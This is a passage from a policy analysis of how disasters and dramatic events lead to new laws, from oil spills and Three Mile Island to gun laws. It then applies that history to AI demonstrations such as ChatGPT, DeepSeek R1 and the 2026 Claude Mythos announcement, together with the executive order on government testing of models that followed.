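Large spills kept happening during these years. The figures below come from Jones, except the *Exxon Valdez* figure, which comes from *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency.

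| Spill | Gallons | Place | What Congress did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | 29 million | Britain and France | Passed a first law on clean-up costs in 1970 |
| Santa Barbara, 1969 | 0.7 million | California | The same 1970 law |
| *Argo Merchant*, 1976 | 8.5 million | Off Nantucket | House passed a bill in 1977 |
| *Amoco Cadiz*, 1978 | 68 million | Brittany | Senate passed a bill too late in the session; a fund for offshore production became law |
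| Ixtoc I, 1979 | 125–140 million | Bay of Campeche, Mexico | House passed a bill in 1980; negotiators dropped it |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million | Alaska | Passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 |

The size of a spill barely predicts whether Congress passed a law. Location matters more, since the two largest spills were in other countries' waters. But Congress also passed no law after the *Argo Merchant* ran aground 27 miles from Nantucket, perhaps because most of its oil drifted out to sea instead of reaching a beach.

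A disaster in another field also hindered oil legislation. Families near Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, had been reporting illness, and in 1980 Congress was ready to pass a law on hazardous waste. The House put its oil provisions in the same bill, but the negotiators removed them. The new law took the nickname "Superfund", which people had first used for the oil fund.

On 16 March 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Jones introduced the bill that finally passed. The idea therefore predated the spill, which exposed how little money the government had. The federal clean-up fund held $7.3 million that June, while Exxon had already spent more than $200 million in Alaska. Jones wrote that, with the spill as backdrop, "I don't know how I could responsibly do otherwise" than push for the bill. That fairly describes how blame works on a legislator, although he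 had already been pushing for such legislation for fourteen years.

The spill also seems to have weakened the House's resistance to state laws, but not immediately. On 21 June 1989 Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to keep federal limits on them. Three more spills followed within three days, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that in November the full House removed the provision, which would have set federal liability standards below those of several states. The House then passed the bill by 375 votes to 5.

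Even then the law took another nine months. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported that little had happened since negotiators began reconciling the two chambers' bills, and that tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might speed up the talks. Both chambers passed the final version unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, almost seventeen months after the spill. Mulkern, a reporter looking back in 2010, noted that this was slow, given that both parties, the industry and environmental groups all agreed a law was needed.

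The Alaskan spill only partly explains the Act. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit the unanimous vote to that spill and the three June spills together. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, argues that a crisis combines with other short-term and long-term factors, which may help or hinder change. Similarly, DeLeo and colleagues cite research that found single events seldom open policy windows and that experience of a problem usually has to accumulate first.

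### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation and nobody was injured, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

Public opinion moved quickly after the accident. Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, a study of Congress after five famous disasters, cites polls from the months before and after it, in which support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 per cent and opposition rose from 30 to 45 per cent.

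Congress held many hearings but rejected the measures that would have cost the industry most. Less costly measures won more votes. In June 1979 the House rejected, by 235 votes to 147, a ban on licensing nuclear plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it rejected a six-month pause on construction permits by 254 to 135, although the pause would have affected eight plants at most and the regulator had already stopped issuing permits. The House did vote 217 to 161 to make the regulator report which reactors met specific safety rules, and 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training inspectors.

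Most of the changes came from outside Congress. President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, compares their performance and uses peer pressure to get results. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international cooperation, American regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The accident was not the only reason. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

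Three Mile Island led to few new laws but major changes in how companies ran reactors. A disaster's effect on legislation depends on whether a regulator with broad powers already exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could change its rules without asking Congress for a new law, so legislators could hold hearings and leave the decisions to others.

### Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Seven years later an accident in the Soviet Union led to two international treaties within five months. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted to an accident only after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden noticed high radiation on 28 April and Sweden pressed for an explanation. One treaty obliges states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets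 terms for helping one another afterwards.

Governments could act so quickly because they already had the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Option Space points out that the Soviet Union was a member, that both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and that its staff knew how to draft treaties as well as how reactors work. The agency had also issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so its drafters had existing texts to work from. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty because its effects stayed in the United States and American rules could deal with them.

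The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was there to act, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. An existing institution therefore makes a quick treaty possible without making it likely. The Chernobyl treaties were also fairly easy to accept, because a duty to warn neighbouring countries asks much less of a government than a duty to rebuild its reactors.

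In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers held off strict regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty has since helped cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98 per cent from its 1990 level.

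The Option Space attributes the short gap between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol to earlier work. The United Nations Environment Programme had already built a forum for negotiation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to expect profits from substitutes and stopped opposing controls. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, persuaded an administration that disliked regulation to support a strong treaty.

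The ozone hole was a discovery rather than an accident, and newspapers could not name anyone it had killed. Of the cases here, it best supports the idea that evidence of future harm can be enough to bring strict rules. But instruments could already measure the damage, and DuPont, the most powerful opponent, had found a reason to change sides. Without that change, the discovery might have led to several more years of argument.

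### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

American drug law had a similar history to the oil law. Under the 1906 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its predecessor could act against false labels, but companies did not need approval to sell a new drug. *Part II* of the agency's own history describes how officials asked for new powers after Franklin Roosevelt's election, including standards for food, control over cosmetics and medical devices, and a clear right to inspect factories. Journalists and consumer groups supported the bill to grant these powers, but it was stuck in Congress for years.

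In autumn 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. FDA inspectors could seize the product only because its name was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, after what the publisher of *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* calls a five-year struggle.

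The deaths changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. Legislators added a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, which directly addressed the cause of the deaths. By the test suggested earlier, this looks more like learning than self-protection, though a legislator could want both. The FDA also had its own reasons to use the moment. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter on the FDA, describes how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to widen their influence.

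### Gun laws after mass shootings

Most of these cases ended in a law or a treaty, so a study of every American state gives a better idea of what usually happens. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, covers 20,409 gun bills from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It also covers 169 public mass shootings that each killed at least four people, excluding gang violence and domestic killings. It compares each state in the year after a shooting with the same state in other years and with states that had no shooting.

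State legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, or two to three extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.4 per cent, and shootings with more television coverage led to more bills. Public mass shootings caused about 0.1 per cent of American gun deaths in the period (940 of roughly 857,000). Poliquin and colleagues calculate that a death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills about 125 times as much as an ordinary gun homicide.

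The figure of 125 is imprecise. It is the effect of mass-shooting deaths divided by that of ordinary homicides, and the estimate for ordinary homicides is so close to zero that the true effect could easily be zero or negative. A small change in that estimate would turn 125 into 50 or 500. Poliquin and colleagues themselves call the comparison rough. Still, the general point is sound that legislators respond to deaths that happen together and are covered on television, but hardly at all to the much larger number that happen one at a time.

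The gun laws that states passed after mass shootings depended on which party controlled the legislature. Poliquin and colleagues had paralegals read each bill twice and mark whether it tightened or loosened gun controls. Republican-controlled legislatures passed about twice as many laws loosening controls as usual after a mass shooting. In Democratic-controlled legislatures, the number of laws of either kind did not change by a statistically clear amount. No group of states passed more laws tightening controls than usual.

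Both parties responded to mass shootings with the remedies they already favoured. Many Republicans think that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so they see a shooting as a reason to loosen restrictions. Texas, for example, abolished its licence requirement for carrying a handgun two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso (Poliquin 2022). Democratic states have sometimes tightened their laws, as California did after the 2015 attack in San Bernardino.

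Both examples are more recent than the study, whose data end in 2014, and the politics have changed since then. Several states tightened their gun laws after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates to have specific policies ready each time the subject made news, which earlier campaigns often had not.

### Do individual legislators change their votes?

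A new law can follow a disaster because legislators have changed their minds, or because the leadership now schedules a vote on a bill that already had the votes to pass. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested the first possibility. They scored 264 California legislators on gun policy from their votes between 2011 and 2022, then checked whether those scores changed after a mass shooting in a legislator's own district. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average change was −0.023, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The average was still indistinguishable from zero after they added five more states, for a total of 28 shootings and 1,864 legislators.

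However, Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had represented a district where a shooting took place, and most said they had introduced bills or voted for measures because of it. One of the five, a Republican, said party leaders pushed the other way, telling him that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in defending his seat. The study's design compares members near a shooting with members farther away, so it would show no effect if a massacre influenced the whole legislature equally.

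Kahn's study compares different votes by the same members of Congress. He took 380 environmental votes in the House from 1973 to 2002, of which fifteen concerned Three Mile Island, Love Canal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* or the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. On those fifteen, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side than on other environmental votes in the same year. The gap narrows once he allows for the bill's sponsor. Sponsors of bills after a disaster had voted with environmentalists 73 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for other sponsors, and their bills went further than moderate members would accept. *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) quotes him as saying that disasters "polarize the Congress".

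Fifteen votes is a small sample, and the average obscures differences between disasters. Members moved towards the environmentalist side after Love Canal and Bhopal. They were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss a vote on a disaster bill, compared with a general absence rate of about 10 per cent. Kahn suggests that some of them opposed the rule but did not want an opponent to use the vote against them in the next campaign. When the House considered its oil spill bill, members disagreed about what the law should contain, and most of the votes on several amendments were close, but few members were willing to oppose the bill itself, which passed the same day by 375 to 5.

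*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, which covers disasters from 1989 to 2014, found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts, and that the change lasted. It was concentrated among members in safe seats, and those who changed did worse at the next election. This fits poorly with the idea that they were simply protecting themselves from blame or defeat, since one would then expect members in marginal seats to change most. It seems more likely that the storms changed some members' beliefs and that only those in safe seats were secure enough to act on them.

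### Conditions that recur

The Option Space lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and a ready solution. The cases above suggest a slightly different list for rules of all kinds, with identifiable victims and an organised coalition in place of cross-border harm and political alignment. The entries in the table are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

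| Event | Clear cause | Identifiable victims | Ready proposal | Organised coalition | Existing institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | FDA | Law in under a year |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Few | Partly | Yes, on both sides | NRC | New practice, few laws |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Increasingly | No | Yes | Yes | UN Environment Programme | Treaty in two years |
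| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in outline | Governments | IAEA | Two treaties in five months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Congressional committees | Law in 17 months |
| Mass shootings, 1989–2014 | Disputed | Yes | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides | State legislatures | More bills; looser laws in Republican states |

None of these conditions is sufficient, and the ozone case shows that not all of them are necessary. The oil bill had a draft, sponsors and a committee for fourteen years without becoming law. Victims seem to do more to make opposing a rule embarrassing than to help decide whether one is needed.

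The table omits the strength of the opposition, which separates the cases better than any of its columns. Strong rules on oil and CFCs came after a main opponent gave way, when the House dropped its demand to override state law and DuPont stopped resisting controls. After Three Mile Island and after mass shootings, opponents did not give way, and legislatures passed mild measures or laws that loosened the rules. A disaster can weaken opponents by making their position shameful, but a profitable substitute for CFCs probably did as much to weaken opposition as the ozone hole over Antarctica.

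The conditions also help explain when a law passes, but not whether it is good. Critics have long complained about the quality of hastily written laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on company accounts, and legislators can weaken a law once the public stops paying attention.

### Events that led to nothing

Almost every list of this kind starts with the events that led to new rules, which can make a condition look important when it is not. Suppose that 100 alarming events happen and 10 lead to a new law. In 8 of those 10, everyone knew who was to blame. A historian who studied only the 10 laws would conclude that a clear culprit is nearly essential. But if there was also a clear culprit in 72 of the other 90 events, then a law followed 8 of the 80 events with a clear culprit and 2 of the 20 without one, which is 10 per cent in both groups. The historian would have to study the events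 that led to no law to see that a clear culprit made no difference.

Disasters that led to no new rules are hard to collect because people forget them. The 1969 fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland is a standard example of a disaster that led to a law, the Clean Water Act of 1972. But the river had caught fire many times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage without leading to any national law. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake was the deadliest in American history, but Birkland notes that local boosters denied the danger, and California's main earthquake laws came after much smaller earthquakes. Sometimes an event is famous partly because a law followed, and people then use its fame to explain the law.

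Some of these studies avoid this problem better than others. Poliquin and colleagues included every public mass shooting that met their definition, whatever legislators did afterwards, so their estimate of how often an event leads to new rules is the most trustworthy here. Birkland's coding covers whole fields over decades, including quiet years. Kahn chose his five disasters because they were famous. He mentions a 1986 chemical spill at Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but drew little coverage in America. The Option Space deliberately included events that produced weak agreements or none, but it also chose cases that people working on AI already like to cite.

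The broader studies generally report smaller effects than the famous cases suggest. Their findings include a 15 per cent increase in bills, little change in votes, and a decline in hearings within a few years. Witnesses and members mentioned Three Mile Island at 52 hearings in the Congress of 1979–80, but at only three in the Congress of 1987–88.

The famous cases are still good evidence of how a rule comes about when one does. We know that Jones's bill existed before the *Exxon Valdez* sailed, that his committee voted in June to override state laws and that the full House reversed this in November. Selection bias doesn't cast doubt on that sequence, but it does mean we can't use it to estimate how many other bills were pending when a disaster happened and still haven't passed.

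## Do demonstrations of AI capability open policy windows?

Most of the events that led to new rules in other fields had already hurt people. The ozone hole is the main exception and the closest precedent for AI, because the events that first alarmed officials about AI were mostly releases and announcements. Three drew attention far beyond the industry: the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because hackers could have used it to find and exploit software flaws.

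### How well demonstrations fit the definition

The table below applies Birkland's conditions for a focusing event to the three cases. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes, for most people | Yes |
| Uncommon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does harm or reveals possible greater harm | Reveals many possible harms, mostly vague | Reveals a threat to America's lead | Reveals a specific threat to software |
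| Falls on a particular place or community | No | Partly, on investors in chip companies | Partly, on banks and others with old software |
| Public and policymakers learn at the same time | Yes | Yes | No, some officials knew first |

The criterion "uncommon" fits model releases less clearly than it seems to. Developers release new models every few weeks, and most releases pass unnoticed outside the industry. If we call a release uncommon because it drew wide attention, we are choosing focusing events by their effects, which is the same mistake as studying only the disasters that led to laws.

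Demonstrations are also planned, unlike accidents such as the grounding of Exxon's tanker. An AI company chooses the launch date, the examples and the wording. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public reactions to ChatGPT, treats its launch as both a focusing event and a "media event", which is what the media scholars Dayan and Katz call a carefully staged occasion that draws a large audience.

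A company can also tell officials about a new capability before it tells the public. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it disclosed that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government. The Treasury met with bank chiefs the same day, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes to those discussions. Early knowledge can let officials hide a problem, as American officials did with asbestos, but here it let them prepare.

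Sceptics see such demonstrations as marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and may bring rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played", but he also thought the announcement showed a need for better regulation. A company can have a commercial motive for describing a real danger, so the motive does not settle whether the danger exists.

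### What officials noticed before ChatGPT

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines an earlier period, when the US government was deciding what kind of problem AI was. It covers 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had selected as its key papers on AI strategy. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and recorded each event and statistic that officials cited as a reason to pay attention to AI. He used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, because events in AI are often drawn out and seldom happen in one place.

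Schiff classed technical advances, victories by computers in games, adoption by industry and government, military and geopolitical developments, and experts' concerns as "traditional" events. He classed protests, scandals and disasters as "transformative". Nearly 96 per cent of the 274 events were traditional, as were 84 per cent of the 294 statistics. Forty of the documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one.

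The documents mention few of the scandals that newspapers had reported, such as wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Nor do they mention the widely covered warnings of well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in 12. The "problem" they raised most often was how to realise AI's benefits.

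This suggests that officials in those years treated demonstrations of what AI could do mainly as a reason to invest in it. The 96 per cent figure overstates the point a little, because it also includes experts' concerns and much else besides demonstrations. Schiff coded the documents alone, and nearly all of them came from the executive branch, so members of Congress may have paid more attention to scandals. His two explanations for the pattern are that officials took up ethical problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and that they avoided problems whose remedies American politics would not accept, such as redistributing income.

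*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a late 2021 experiment in which stories about AI's effects on society were as persuasive to US state legislators as expert information. A public demonstration may persuade legislators partly by supplying such a story, though the experiment did not test demonstrations.

State legislators became interested in regulating AI without an event to prompt them. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of state laws, reports broad support from both parties in the early years, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the newness of the subject. If so, an issue can have a policy window because the parties haven't yet taken sides.

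### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The technology was less novel than the reaction suggested. Software developers had been paying to use similar models for months, but now anyone could try one for free. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, had prompted much less public discussion.

Political interest in AI was also rising before 2022. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 bills in the 2019–2020 Congress that dealt with or mentioned AI. Mentions of AI in legislation and congressional reports had more than tripled since the previous Congress. A graph that began in November 2022 would leave out this growth and overstate ChatGPT's effect.

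The best evidence of a change in officials' opinions comes from a survey that happened to be carried out both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. That is a large change for one year, but the survey had no comparison group that had not heard of ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of the launch from that of other events in the same months. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of larger models. Local officials also have little say over such models.

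ChatGPT changed a law that the European Union was already working on. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring or medical devices, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Member states noticed this gap well before ChatGPT. In November 2022, shortly before the launch, their representatives agreed on a text that would have applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and left the details for later.

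After the launch, the European Parliament adopted a position in June 2023 that added specific duties for the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn because they wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to provide technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with exceptions for some open models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

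Without ChatGPT, the EU would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act, perhaps somewhat sooner, but with a vaguer provision on general-purpose models. ChatGPT strengthened those who already wanted firm rules for these models, and it arrived while the draft law could still be amended. The Elixir deaths changed American drug law in much the same way.

The British case depended more on ChatGPT and the events that followed it. In March 2023 the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, without a new law. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and by June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United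 States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

A British prime minister probably would not have hosted an AI safety summit in 2023 without the attention that ChatGPT had brought to AI. But no country had a treaty or licensing law ready to propose, and the result was a declaration and two AI safety institutes, one British and one American, that would test advanced models for their governments. Neither institute could legally compel a company to hand over a model, so they relied on voluntary agreements. The American institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was still testing models when Mythos appeared.

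In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but Congress mostly held hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the industry's influence on early debate about AI legislation by examining six of these hearings, all held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses testified for about 15 hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested at the first hearing that the government license the most capable models. By contrast, Congress did not look to Exxon to describe the problem and propose the remedy after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Legislators are more willing to hear from a company whose product has impressed them and has not yet harmed anyone.

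Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. In preliminary results, they found that academics steered the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet, and they suggest that the debate had become more concerned with risk. ChatGPT could therefore change the subject of public debate without putting any pressure on a particular minister to act.

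### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. A week later, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell by 17 per cent in a day, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

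R1 could have alarmed officials for the same reason as any other capable model. DeepSeek also let anyone download it, so no company could withdraw it or monitor how people used it. But most American politicians worried instead that China might overtake the United States, and a rule on American developers would not reduce that risk and might increase it. In the expected-blame model, the release barely raised officials' estimate of the chance of an accident, but it made a strict rule much riskier politically.

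The American turn against AI regulation in 2025 began before R1 had attracted much notice. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order, and he did so on the day of his inauguration. On 23 January, four days before share prices fell, he ordered his staff to prepare a plan for American leadership in AI. Without DeepSeek, the administration would probably have followed much the same policy, but with weaker arguments for it. In February Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at an international summit in Paris, which France had planned as an "action" summit long before R1. In the same week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

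R1 did lead quickly to some restrictions, but they applied specifically to DeepSeek. Within ten days of R1's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app. Australia and Texas banned the app from government devices, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal ones. There was a precedent, since Congress had banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from federal devices in 2022. These rules were easy to support because they burdened a foreign company whose users had free alternatives.

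R1 might have affected the debate over exports of advanced chips more than any other policy debate, but people on both sides took it as proof that they were right. Opponents of export controls argued that a Chinese company had succeeded despite them. Supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued that China would do far better with unlimited chips. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule to control exports of chips and of the trained weights of AI models to most of the world. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Yet a month earlier the Trump administration had restricted sales to China of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls, a step it reversed that summer. Export policy thus did not clearly move in either direction.

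R1 seems to have had a lasting effect on the arguments officials used. It made the race with China look close, and opponents of new rules cited that race in 2026, when a different kind of demonstration led the same administration to consider testing models before release.

### Claude Mythos and the alarm of April 2026

Nothing in the Trump administration's record suggested that it would want to test AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists the administration's main steps on AI, including a July 2025 plan to promote exports of AI technology, a December order against state AI laws and a March 2026 proposal for a single national standard. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies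 to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one test, Anthropic's security team had compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products first. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing.

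On the same day, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several of America's largest banks in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. The meeting was private, but the press learned of it within days. Some of Bloomberg's sources saw Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

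Officials in other countries reacted just as fast. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported that by the middle of the month European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors were preparing questions for the banks they oversee. In May the ECB called lenders to an urgent meeting. European banks had a particular grievance because they had no access to Mythos while some American banks did. According to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*, the ECB encouraged American lenders with access to share what they learned.

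Mortgage Professional America's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators* reported that in the summer the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to 110 banks and required each to submit a plan for dealing with AI-related cyber risks by the end of October. The ECB postponed a separate survey of the banks' computer systems to free staff for the work. The Reuters reporter Canepa found regulators elsewhere less willing to issue instructions. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach that "it's not about issuing edicts", and the Federal Reserve also favoured a lighter touch.

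As after Three Mile Island, regulators could act without a new law. Bank supervisors already had examiners and rules on cyber risk, and after a large theft from a bank, the public would be quick to ask what its supervisor had done to prevent it. No agency had comparable powers over the companies that develop AI models, so the administration had to decide whether to create some.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

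Officials spent weeks that spring negotiating an executive order. The draft invited developers to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. CAISI was already testing models from companies that agreed, but its experts did not necessarily have the classified information or specialist skills needed to judge the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a contest among agencies over who would be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, which the intelligence agencies wanted to take over, while Bessent's Treasury was already leading much of the response to Mythos.

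Advisers also disagreed about how far to go. In May Hassett suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The draft order ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of them were already travelling to Washington. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies developing advanced models. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later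 president could easily make it compulsory.

The opponents' success depended on allies inside the White House. Semafor reported that they had won over officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the order was "just something doomers wanted" and that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

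Neither the industry nor Trump's own party was united against the order. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, and OpenAI was also seeking state-level rules with the White House's permission. More than 60 of Trump's prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll the next day in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release. An advocacy group's poll is not neutral evidence, but other polls had also found that most Republicans were worried about AI.

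The dispute therefore set a large but loosely organised majority against a few people who could phone the president. Only the order's opponents could point to an immediate cost. No one had yet suffered a serious attack using Mythos, so its supporters had no victims to speak for them, as they would have had after an oil spill or a poisoning.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after he had cancelled the first one. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the two texts nearly identical, except that the period for government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The lobbying weakened the order but did not stop it, which suggests that the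 concern behind it was more than momentary.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public can use the model.

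Another section has the Treasury lead the formation of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. It expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

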